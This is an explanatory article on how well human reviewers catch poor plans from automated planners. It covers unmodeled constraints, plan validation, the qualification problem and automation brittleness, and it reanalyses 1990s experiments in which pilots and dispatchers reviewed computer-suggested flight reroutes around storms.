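# How well people catch what an automated planner leaves out: experiments on flight planning and other plan review

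## Why a valid plan can be a bad plan, and what the reviewer must notice

Automated planning uses computer programs to work out a course of action in advance. Given a description of the present situation and a goal, the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. It usually looks for the sequence that uses the least time, fuel or other resources. Airlines use such programs to choose routes and altitudes, and researchers have tried using them to plan the daily work of a Mars lander.

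A planning program computes its answer only from its model, which is its builders' description of the facts, actions, constraints and costs. If the model omits something important, the program can return a plan that meets every condition in the model and is still a bad choice. The usual protection is to have a person review the plan before anyone acts on it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether reviewers notice what the program left out, in studies of pilots, airline staff, operators of unmanned vehicles and, more recently, people reading plans written by language models.

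### What a planner works from

A state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. Constraints rule out some states or actions, and a cost function gives each complete plan a number so that the program can rank them. The search, in its simplest form, applies every action whose preconditions are met in the starting state, then repeats this from each new state until it reaches states that satisfy the goal. It then keeps the path with the lowest cost.

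In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues list what a full description of the problem of rerouting an aircraft in flight would contain. The state includes the aircraft's position, speed, weight and fuel consumption, the weather along its route and every alternative, passengers' connections, crew availability, airport conditions, and similar facts about any other aircraft whose path might interfere. The actions are changes of altitude, speed, route or destination. Some constraints are hard, such as not landing on a runway that is too short, while others can be relaxed. At the time, 33,000 feet was reserved for eastbound flights over the continental United States, but a controller might let a westbound flight use it when there was no eastbound traffic nearby. The cost function is the hardest part to write, because safety, fuel,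 time and comfort all count and it is not clear how human planners weigh them against each other.

The programs that Smith and colleagues reviewed included much less than this. OPTIM, from 1983, computed a near-optimal altitude profile from winds and temperatures, but only along a horizontal route that someone had already chosen. Diverter, from 1990, scored alternative airports on factors such as runways, weather and fuel, and recommended the one with the best score. It left out passengers' connections, and pilots had no way to add them.

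People can leave a consideration out of a model even when they know it matters. Smith and colleagues wrote that the state description needs measures of uncertainty about the weather forecast as well as the best guess. But the flight-planning tool they built and tested on pilots had no such measures, and its route-finding function treated forecasts as if they were the actual weather.

### Why checking the plan against the model does not find the gap

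An unmodeled constraint is something that affects whether a plan is good but is missing from the planner's model. From here on, "poor plan" means one that satisfies the model but is a bad choice once an unmodeled constraint is considered.

A flight planner's model might contain an action, "fly from A to B", with two preconditions: the aircraft is at waypoint A, and the forecast shows the leg to waypoint B clear of storms. The effects are that the aircraft is at B and has less fuel. Today's forecast shows the leg clear, so the planner uses the action. A second program then checks the plan against the same model. It places the aircraft at A, looks up the forecast, finds the leg clear, moves the aircraft to B, subtracts the fuel and reports that the plan is valid.

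The pilot cares about a different condition, which is that the leg will be clear when the aircraft gets there in forty minutes. The model doesn't include this condition, so the checking program can't evaluate it and gives the same report whether or not the storm drifts across the leg. The checker is working correctly, so improving it would not help.

Working validators follow this pattern. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a tool that checks plans written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that planning researchers share. VAL steps through the plan from the initial state. At each step it checks that the actions' preconditions hold in the current state, then removes the facts that the actions make false, adds the ones they make true and updates the quantities. The plan is valid if every step can execute and the goal holds in the final state. A planning competition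 used VAL on several thousand plans, far more than anyone could have checked by hand.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (2005), a second paper by the same three researchers, applied VAL to plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that had failed on arrival in December 2003. One plan called for the lander's arm to photograph a rock and then examine it under a microscope. VAL reported that the microscope would be neither in focus nor in position, and proposed adding a focusing step and another arm movement. It could detect the focus problem because the model already contained the condition that the microscope must be in focus. Without that condition, VAL would have missed the problem. The Beagle 2 model began with over 50 actions and grew to nearly 70 during the analysis, and a validator cannot detect when such a list is complete.

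Howey and colleagues write that some goals cannot be expressed in any planning language because they are political, ambiguous, secretive or liable to change. They add that a proof that a planner is sound holds only relative to its authors' own formulation of what the language means. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) describe a smaller gap, inside the validator itself. They warn that optimisations in VAL's code sometimes obscure how it relates to the definition of PDDL, so the program might implement a slightly different meaning from the intended one. Formal methods can narrow that gap by comparing the code with the written definition, but an unmodeled constraint has no written definition to compare against.

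### The qualification problem

Adding the missing condition still leaves others out. "The forecast shows the leg clear" can become "the forecast shows the leg clear and the forecast is reliable", but the leg must also be free of military activity, the navigation equipment must be working, the controller must agree, and so on.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this the qualification problem. His example in the 1980 paper *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and of matching size. McCarthy imagines an obstinate listener who objects that the boat might leak and, once that is settled, that there might be a sea monster. A rule that listed many such conditions would be almost impossible to apply, and people could still think of more.

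His own proposal was to stop listing. The rule should be that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the program should then conjecture that the only things preventing it are those that its facts force it to accept. For a property P and a set of facts A(P), circumscription is the schema

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

The formula means that if some property Φ meets every requirement that the facts place on P, and only things with P have Φ, then everything with P has Φ. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the use of this leg", and suppose that the facts mention no obstacle. Then Φ can be a property that nothing has. Both conditions on the left hold, so it follows that nothing prevents the use of the leg. If someone adds the fact that there is a storm on the leg, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

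The method lets a program act without an endless list, but it does not supply the missing facts. McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention makes that a safe assumption. On a real riverbank, he would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis, and he notes that a program might either carry out its plan at once or first look for further facts that would change it. Human review in effect gives that search to a person.

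Later work tried to handle the problem during execution. In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher describe a system that plans on the assumption that actions succeed as they normally do, and reconsiders those assumptions when an action unexpectedly fails. This works when the system can detect the failure and still has time to recover. A poor route often doesn't meet those conditions. The aircraft may land late and short of fuel without any evident failure along the way, or the trouble may appear only when the better route is two hundred miles behind.

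### Four sources of brittleness

Engineers call a program brittle when it gives poor answers, without warning, in situations that its model does not cover. The lack of warning is what makes the property dangerous, since the bad answer appears on the same screen and in the same format as the good ones. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton name four ways in which it arises:

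- The designer could not anticipate every situation in which people would use the system.
- The designer knew the model was too simple and chose it anyway, because of cost, time or the limits of the technology.
- The designer misjudged how the system would behave in certain situations.
- The programmers did not correctly implement the design.

These leave a reviewer in different positions. At least one person knows about a deliberate simplification and could print it beside the plan, for example as "this route assumes the forecast is right". Testing can expose misjudged behaviour, and comparing the code with the specification can expose faults. If the designer did not anticipate a situation, there is no known assumption to print and the specification does not cover it, so someone has to look at the plan and think of the situation themselves.

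Reviewers may not be able to do that. Hoffman and Woods (2005) argue that everyone's knowledge of a field is always incomplete and somewhat simplified, including that of the people who build the technology. The same must be true of reviewers, so a reviewer adds protection only where he or she knows something the designer didn't. Better software has not removed the problem, which Rayo, Smith and colleagues still treated as an important focus of research in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (2017).

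### A worked example with two routes

The following figures are invented. An aircraft must get past a line of storms. The eastern route runs through a gap between two of them and burns 10,000 lb of fuel. The western route goes around the whole line and burns 10,800 lb. If the gap closes, the aircraft on the eastern route must turn back and go round, which costs another 4,000 lb. Write p for the chance that the gap closes. The expected fuel is then

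- East: 10,000 + 4,000p
- West: 10,800

The two are equal when 4,000p = 800, or p = 0.2, so East is the better choice only if the chance of closure is below one in five.

Suppose the forecast shows the gap staying open. A planner that treats the forecast as certain in effect sets p, the chance of closure, to 0. It compares 10,000 lb with 10,800 lb and picks the eastern route, whether the true chance is 2% or 60%. At p = 0.5, the eastern route burns 12,000 lb of fuel on average, 1,200 lb more than the western one. These figures also leave out the risk of flying close to a thunderstorm.

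The reviewer sees two routes and two fuel figures, both correct under the planner's assumptions. To reject the eastern route, the reviewer has to notice that the 10,000 depends on the gap staying open, and must have some idea of how often such gaps close. A rough idea is enough if the reviewer can tell whether the chance is clearly above or clearly below one in five.

Reviewers may not learn this quickly from experience. Suppose p, the chance that the gap closes, is 0.3. The eastern route is now the poor choice, at 11,200 lb on average, yet on seven flights out of ten the gap stays open and the crew saves 800 lb. A reviewer who learns from results will mostly see the program's choice turn out well.

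A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good plan. At p = 0.1 the eastern route uses 10,400 lb of fuel on average, and the program's choice is sound even though its reasoning is flawed. A wary reviewer who sends the flight west wastes 400 lb on average.

### Counting what the reviewer catches

Two rates are therefore needed. The catch rate is the share of poor plans that reviewers reject or repair. The false rejection rate is the share of good plans that they reject.

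Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner produces 1,000 plans, 50 of them poor. The reviewer catches 60% of the poor plans and rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected or repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor plans | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good plans | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Without review, all 50 poor plans would go through. The reviewer stops 30 of them and lets 20 through, but also rejects 95 good plans, so about three of every four rejections are mistakes. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile only if letting a poor plan through does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (95 divided by 30). That could easily be true in aviation, but it might not be for a delivery schedule.

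Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects every plan has a perfect catch rate, and one who approves every plan never makes a false rejection. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, since the reviewer in the table is right about 885 plans in 1,000, while someone who approved every plan would be right about 950. An experiment that uses only poor plans can measure a catch rate, but its results cannot distinguish reviewers who recognize poor plans from those who reject most plans. Calculating either rate also requires someone other than the reviewer to judge which plans were poor, which is easy in an invented example but often hard with real weather.

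### The person in the loop

The standard answer to brittleness is to keep a person "in the loop", so that the program proposes and the person decides. This assumes that the person will supply what the model lacks. Smith, McCoy and Layton call the person the typical "safety valve", and they tested this arrangement in a 1997 paper with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline employees who plan and follow flights and share legal responsibility for them with the captain.

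Relying on a reviewer to catch what the planner left out assumes that the reviewer knows about the missing consideration, will think of it while looking at this particular plan, and will give it enough weight to overrule a specific recommendation with numbers attached. Professional training ensures the first of these, so every airline pilot knows that forecasts can be wrong.

Smith and colleagues argue that a sensible design has to assume that designers and users both make errors. One argument for giving people more of the work is that anyone who has to stay involved will notice when something is unusual. Smith and colleagues call the extreme form of this argument a straw man.

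The best-known reason to doubt that human review will catch a planner's errors is older than the flight-planning experiments. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a control system runs the process and an operator watches, ready to step in. Her central point is that automation takes away the practice and involvement the operator needs to watch well.

Operators who only monitor lose practice first. Physical skills fade without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. An operator's knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less often it is used, and it develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

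Involvement also matters because an operator who is running a process keeps a current picture of it in mind, made up of raw readings, predictions and decisions already taken. That picture takes time to build. Manual operators, she notes, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks this picture and decides on minimal information. A person handed a finished plan is in a similar position, because the program has already compared the alternatives, and the doubtful forecast might have come up during that comparison.

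If the computer's decisions can be fully specified, it makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors, so the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge, at some "meta-level", whether the decisions are acceptable. But the computer may be there because human judgement was not good enough for the job, and Bainbridge asks which of the two the monitor should then believe. She calls the monitor's task impossible. The person could work the problem out independently, but she cites a study in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

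Her argument fits plan review only in part. A validator can take over the rule-checking that she thought hopeless for a person, leaving the reviewer to judge whether the plan is acceptable. Unlike a chemical process, a plan also doesn't change while someone reads it, and Bainbridge grants that people who are not short of time can be impressive problem solvers. Someone reviewing next week's schedule is better placed than a pilot with a storm ahead. Her paper draws on scattered studies of vigilance, skill and workload to explain why monitors might miss a bad decision, but it does not measure how often they do. Measuring that requires giving reviewers a poor plan and counting how many accept it.

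## Pilots and dispatchers reviewing computer-generated reroutes

In the early 1990s, researchers from Ohio State University and their partners asked thirty airline pilots to reroute four flights around bad weather (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*). On one flight, the planning program's preferred route ran between two severe thunderstorms. Each pilot used one of three versions of the program, which differed in how much of the planning they did and how early they showed a route of their own. The experiment therefore bears on whether pilots catch a poor plan and whether the software's design changes how many of them do.

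### The Flight-Planning Test Bed

The researchers built the program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, only for experiments. Smith, Layton and McCoy write in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that they based it on an analysis of how five airline crews worked in a simulator and meant to study aids for dispatchers as well as flight crews. Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992) call it a part-task simulation in *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*. It reproduced the planning but not the flying, and it recorded everything the user did.

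It ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. The left screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its planned routes and whatever weather the user asked for, such as fronts, cloud, radar returns or winds. Users could switch between the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. With the forecast, the map also showed where the aircraft would be by then on each route. Users could zoom in on any part of the map.

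The right screen showed one route leg by leg, like a spreadsheet, with a one-word turbulence rating for each leg. Clicking the rating brought up the pilot reports it was based on. A panel at the bottom compared up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, fuel left on arrival and distance. For every route, the program worked out the altitudes at which the plane would burn the least fuel in the forecast winds.

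### Three versions of the program

In the sketching-only version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points. The program filled in the altitudes, times and fuel but never proposed a route.

In the search-on-request version, the pilot could still sketch routes by hand. He could also enter a destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the program returned the shortest route within those limits. He could then compare his own routes with the program's.

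The automatic-suggestion version had both tools, but it also ran the search automatically. As soon as it detected a problem on the original route, it looked for a route to the same destination with no forecast turbulence or rain. The pilot saw the result when the case opened. This is a suggestion-first design, meaning it shows its plan before the person has worked on the problem.

Only the pilots given an automatic suggestion reviewed a plan from the start. The sketching-only pilots had no plan to review, but they are needed for comparison because some pilots might choose a poor route even without a computer suggesting it.

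Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines volunteered. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each version of the software. Each session took three hours, about half of it spent on software training. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, talking aloud. They were asked to decide what the aircraft should do. Pilots with the automatic suggestion were also told that the computer had proposed a route based on no turbulence and no precipitation, and that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

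### Three flights on which the program's route was sound

Case 1 was a summer flight from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, near Chicago. Five minutes after take-off, the radar showed a solid line of thunderstorms across the route, with tops at 37,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet, and the forecast showed the gap between two storm cells closing, so the pilot had to fly around the storms.

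All thirty pilots went north. The program's northern route turned back towards Chicago early, close to the storm's forecast position. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask the program to search for a route took that one, as did nine of the ten who were shown it automatically. Of the ten who could only sketch their own routes, two chose it and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues report a p-value below 0.004, meaning that differences at least this large would have less than a 0.4% chance of occurring if the program's design had no effect.

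The researchers judged both the close route and the wider ones in Case 1 reasonable, but the case shows that the software's design changed how much room pilots left for an error in the forecast. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would lead pilots to think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not noticed that the prediction applied to Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty much as the pilots with the automatic suggestion did.

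Sketching had a cost as well. Two of the sketching-only pilots left the original route later than they could have, which used more fuel.

That disadvantage was larger in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with another solid line of storms ahead. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting. The southern routes that pilots chose used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, while nine of the ten search-on-request pilots and all ten with the automatic suggestion went north. Three of the sketching-only pilots never opened the wind map. The program included winds in its model, so pilots who used its route benefited whether or not they had checked the map.

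In Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans met a single storm near Dallas that was drifting slowly north-east. The route north of the storm was shorter, but pilots' rule of thumb is to pass a storm on its upwind side, which here was the south. The southern route used 368 lb (about 2%) more fuel and took three minutes longer. Pilots could also stay on the original route and fly over the storm, with some turbulence. Ten of the thirty pilots decided that the southern route was worth the extra fuel. Seven of the ten pilots given the automatic suggestion took the program's northern route, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers saw no objective way to decide which of these pilots were right.

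### The route between two storms

For Case 3, Layton and colleagues used real data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and chose a weather pattern that would make the program give bad advice. A flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, had been in the air for two minutes. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest was directly on the planned route. The aircraft's ceiling was again 33,000 feet. The forecast showed the storms moving north and slightly east.

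The program could produce two routes, depending on the limits it was given. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the shortest acceptable route went west. If the pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, the western route was unacceptable and the program returned one to the east. The eastern route passed between two large, severe storm cells and very close to where an intense cell was forecast. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and the two cells might have joined across the aircraft's path.

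The stricter limits therefore led to the more dangerous route. The search made no allowance for forecast error, so it treated a narrow gap between storms the same as open sky. A cautious pilot might well take "no turbulence, no precipitation" to mean that the route was safe, when it meant only that the forecast showed none along it.

The gap's distance made it even harder to rely on. It was near Wichita Falls, roughly 500 nautical miles from Cheyenne. An airliner takes more than an hour to fly that far, and the test bed's forecast reached only one hour ahead.

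One of the ten sketching-only pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten search-on-request pilots and four of the ten who saw it automatically. The researchers judged this route poor. In the debriefing, one sketching-only pilot and one pilot with the automatic suggestion said they preferred the western route to the eastern one they had chosen.

The table gives the route choices for all four cases. Each group had ten pilots.

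| Case | Choice | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Program's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | South of the storm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
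| | Original route | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Not all of the nine sketching-only pilots who avoided the eastern route in Case 3 found a good alternative. One went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route. In the air, such searching would take time and attention that a crew might be short of.

### The catch rate, and what to compare it with

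Of the ten pilots who opened Case 3 with the poor eastern route already on the screen, six rejected it and four accepted it, a catch rate of 60%. The same ten pilots accepted nearly all of the program's sound advice. One rejected its route in Case 1 and none went against its choice of direction in Case 2, which makes one rejection in twenty. Including the three who rejected the northern route in Case 4 makes it four in thirty, although those three had a defensible reason. So these pilots did distinguish between good and poor plans, rejecting the poor one much more often.

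The suggestion probably did not cause all four acceptances, because one sketching-only pilot drew and chose the same eastern route on his own. If about one pilot in ten would do that anyway, the suggestion caused roughly three of the four. Layton and colleagues conclude that the design could "induce" 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan, but the comparison with the sketching-only group supports a smaller effect of about 30 percentage points.

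In the longer NASA version of the study, Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept the poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, so if one more sketching-only pilot had accepted it, the ratio would have been two to one.

The search-on-request figure of three in ten is harder to interpret because pilots in that group saw the eastern route only if they asked for no turbulence and no rain. Pilots who asked for looser limits got the western route instead. The figure therefore cannot be read as the share of pilots who missed the fault in a plan that all ten had seen.

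Nine of the ten pilots who were given an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching-only pilots and three of the search-on-request pilots. At least three of the four who accepted the suggested eastern route must therefore have explored another direction in detail, so a failure to look at alternatives does not fully explain the error.

### How much ten pilots per group can show

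The 1994 paper reports significance tests for several of its comparisons, but not for the route choices in Case 3. Of the twenty pilots in the sketching-only and automatic-suggestion groups, five chose the eastern route, one in one group and four in the other. If the design made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time (two-sided p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small). By the usual 5% standard, this is weak evidence that the design affected the pilots' choices.

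An exact 95% confidence interval also shows this uncertainty by giving the range of underlying rates that fit a count reasonably well.

| Version | Chose the eastern route | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Search on request | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |

The intervals overlap widely, and a single underlying rate anywhere from 12% to 45% would fit all three counts. Newcombe's method gives an interval for the difference between the sketching-only and automatic-suggestion groups that runs from 8 percentage points fewer poor choices with the suggestion to 60 points more. The interval for the 60% catch rate is also wide, from 26% to 88%.

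An experiment of this size could have detected only a very large effect in Case 3, so the high p-value is not evidence that the suggestion was harmless. Since one of the ten sketching-only pilots chose the poor eastern route, seven of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion would have had to choose it for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, researchers would need nearly forty pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

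Combining the two groups whose versions could propose a route strengthens the evidence only a little. Seven of those twenty pilots chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who had only the sketching tool, and the p-value falls to 0.21.

For Case 2, where the results favoured the program, Layton and colleagues report a chi-square test at p < 0.044. That test is an approximation and becomes unreliable when the expected numbers are small. Here the expected number of pilots going anywhere but north was below two per group. An exact test on the same counts gives p of about 0.09. However, the researchers had predicted that sketching-only pilots would struggle to find the efficient route, and comparing that group with the other two combined gives 0.03. The evidence that a route search helps pilots avoid inefficient detours is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence, from Case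 3 alone, that it leads them into dangerous ones.

Case 1 gives the clearest result. Nine of ten pilots with the automatic suggestion took the program's route, compared with two of ten sketching-only pilots (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). Showing pilots a route clearly affected which route they chose. It is reasonable to expect the same influence when the route is bad, and the Case 3 counts point in that direction, but they aren't enough to determine how strong the influence is.

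### What the experiment left out

All the evidence about poor plans comes from one weather pattern and one route. Testing more pilots on the same map would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how pilots handle other poor plans. If the route's danger had been more obvious, perhaps no pilots would have been misled, and if it had been less obvious, most of the sketching-only pilots might have been misled too. Estimating how often pilots catch poor reroutes in general would require testing them on a varied set.

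The fixed order of the cases also makes the result harder to interpret. Every pilot met the storms in the same sequence, so practice with the software should have affected the groups about equally. But by Case 3, the pilots with the automatic suggestion had seen the program give sound advice twice, while the sketching-only pilots had seen it give none. Some pilots may have accepted the Case 3 suggestion because the earlier ones were good. If so, the result might be closer to airline work, where pilots will have far more trust in a program that has been right for months. Varying the order could have separated the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of having seen good ones before.

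Nobody flew the chosen routes, either. A real crew heading for the gap could watch it on the aircraft's weather radar and turn away if it began to close. One search-on-request pilot chose a western route but said he might change it as the weather developed, and a sketching-only pilot said he would start out on a far western route while he kept looking at others. The experiment counted first decisions, and crews might have corrected some of the poor ones later. But a crew that has flown several hundred miles towards the gap has less fuel and fewer ways around the weather.

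The pilots in the study also decided alone, whereas on a real flight a first officer, a controller or a dispatcher could question the choice. Layton and colleagues suggest using this redundancy, for example by letting a flight crew review the paths a dispatcher proposes, or letting a dispatcher review the crew's.

### The same cases given to dispatchers

Dispatchers are the more natural users of such a tool because they plan routes every day. They also have practice overruling software. Airline programs have often computed the cheapest route for fuel without regard to the weather, so on stormy days dispatchers have had to combine that route with weather information from several sources and pick another. That experience might make them quicker than pilots to distrust a route through a gap.

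In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment for NASA with 27 airline dispatchers, in a study they describe as identical to the one with pilots. They wanted to learn when the program's suggestions influence dispatchers, for better or worse, and how the suggestions change the way dispatchers think. They also asked about the design of the test bed, and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan and find a good one.

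The abstract of that report lists these questions but gives no results. Four years later, Smith, McCoy and Layton analysed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together in their paper on brittleness. They write in the abstract that a recommendation shown early in a person's own work on a problem can affect both how the person assesses the situation and how they weigh the alternatives. When the program's brittleness produces a poor recommendation, they add, it can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. Neither abstract gives the number of dispatchers who chose the eastern route with each version, so we can't use the abstracts to compare the dispatchers' catch rate with the pilots' or to pool the two groups.

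A hypothetical example shows how much those counts could matter. Suppose nine dispatchers used each version and behaved much as the pilots did, with one of nine choosing the eastern route after sketching and four of nine after the automatic suggestion. The combined figures for pilots and dispatchers would be two of 19 and eight of 19, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.06. If one more dispatcher had accepted the suggestion, the p-value would be 0.03. The choices of a few dispatchers could therefore make a suggestive result fairly convincing, or undo it.

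The joint paper's conclusion, which concerns recommendations that arrive before the person has formed a view, is also more specific than the pilots' route choices can support. In the pilot study, comparing the automatic-suggestion and search-on-request groups isolates timing most closely, because both had the same search tool and only the first received a route without asking. In Case 3 those groups differed by one pilot, four against three. Support for the claim about timing has to come from the dispatchers' choices, or from what the planners looked at and said while deciding.

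## Why experienced planners accepted the poor route

Most of the pilots who accepted the program's suggested route in Case 3 had first worked out a route in another direction, and all of them had looked at the radar weather, so blind acceptance cannot be the general explanation.

Layton and colleagues looked for a better explanation in what the pilots said as they worked and in the software's record of what they opened. They sorted the possible routes into classes, such as north or south of a storm, and counted the pilots who had displayed flight plans from more than one class.

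| Case | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In Case 1, the pilots who had a route search explored less than the sketching-only pilots (p < 0.01), as the researchers had expected. In Case 3, the pilots with the automatic suggestion explored the most (p < 0.022). That comparison probably overstates their exploration, because the suggested route seems to have counted as one class. These pilots had to add only one route of their own, while a sketching-only pilot had to draw two. Even so, pilots who saw a suggestion clearly still tried other routes. They may have wanted a second option because Case 3 looked difficult, or they may have become quicker with the tools by then.

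### Drawing a route one leg at a time

The best evidence about what the pilots were thinking comes from Case 1, where the program's route was reasonable but passed close to the storm. At a navigation point called DPR, a pilot going north could carry on east, well clear of the storm, or begin turning south towards Chicago on a shorter route that ran near the storm's forecast position.

A sketching-only pilot had to click on the next point himself, so he zoomed in on this part of the map. This showed him how close the southern leg came to the storm as he was deciding whether to take it. The pilots who stayed farther north talked about the forecast being wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

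Eighteen of the twenty pilots who had a route search never looked closely at that choice. They viewed the finished route on the national map and concluded it was fine. One of them, pilot C4, asked the program for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation. (The letter in each label gives the version: S for sketching only, C for search on request and A for automatic suggestion.) He then said he wanted to "check and make sure", but he read only the estimated arrival time and fuel. Both looked good, but neither could show him what would happen if the storm moved. Pilot A9 was more thorough. In their longer account, Smith and colleagues report that he compared the radar, the winds, the passengers' comfort and the arrival figures before accepting the suggestion but still did not mention that the forecast might be wrong.

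The counts show no effect of when the program's route appeared, so they give no evidence that a suggestion does harm by arriving early. Pilot C3 had decided to go north before he asked for a route, and he said the program's answer "looks like about what I would have in mind". He took the route close to the storm, as did nearly all the pilots in his group and in the automatic-suggestion group. In Case 1, it apparently mattered whether the pilot or the program chose the individual legs.

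Sketching a route could prompt a pilot to consider that the forecast might be wrong, even if he later rejected the route. While drawing a southern detour in Case 1, pilot S1 remarked that the storm "could move a little further south" than forecast, and he moved his route to allow for it. He then dropped the detour because it was longer.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they do not report how many pilots in each group mentioned forecast error. Pilots may also have considered forecast error without mentioning it. Another possibility is that sketching-only pilots left wide margins because drawing a route by hand is imprecise. A direct test would be to give pilots the finished route, make them zoom in at DPR before deciding, and see whether they moved north.

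### Rejecting the western route because of turbulence

Case 3 shows a different failure. Pilot A9 compared the suggested eastern route with the original one on arrival figures and turbulence before he opened any weather map. He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route through Roswell, New Mexico. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet on the last third of that route, so he rejected it and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

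Several other pilots with the automatic suggestion also produced a western route, found turbulence on it and went back to the suggestion because they saw no other option. Layton and colleagues identify two errors. The pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion instead of comparing the routes overall. They then accepted the suggestion by default, without asking whether the storms on either side of it might grow.

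The program's route was also bound to do well on the criterion they used, forecast turbulence, because the program had searched for a path without any. A pilot who checks the route on a display of the same forecast repeats part of the program's work, so agreement between the two is little evidence that the forecast is right.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study a general form of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, a person has some private information, receives a recommendation from an AI system and may combine the two badly. Part of the recommendation's effect depends on how much information it adds to what the person already has. One mistake they consider is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. Pilots make this mistake when they see a clear path on the forecast map and then become more confident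 because the program, using the same forecast, chose that path.

Pilot C8 met the same obstacle as A9 but dealt with it differently. Using the search-on-request version, he looked briefly at the weather and asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. The program returned the eastern route, so he too saw the poor plan before drawing anything of his own. After studying the weather further, he sketched a western route, found turbulence near its end and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He then tried a variation, spent considerable time on the weather trends and chose his first western sketch.

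A pilot could therefore fix the turbulence problem that made A9 reject the western route, and A9 had the same tools as C8. Both pilots saw the poor route early, so the order in which they saw it cannot explain the difference, though C8 had asked for his and A9 had not. With one pilot on each side, the contrast may just reflect two people's habits.

Pilot C3 asked for light turbulence and light precipitation, as he had in the first two cases, and took the western route that the program returned, so he never had to judge the eastern route.

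### The pilot who drew the poor route himself

Pilot S6 had only the sketching tool and built the eastern route one point at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he chose to fly to Amarillo, Texas, rather than Tucumcari, New Mexico, because Amarillo was farther from a storm west of Tucumcari. From Amarillo he compared the next few points and chose Wichita Falls, which took him between the two severe storms. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one. In the debriefing, he said the western route was clearly preferable.

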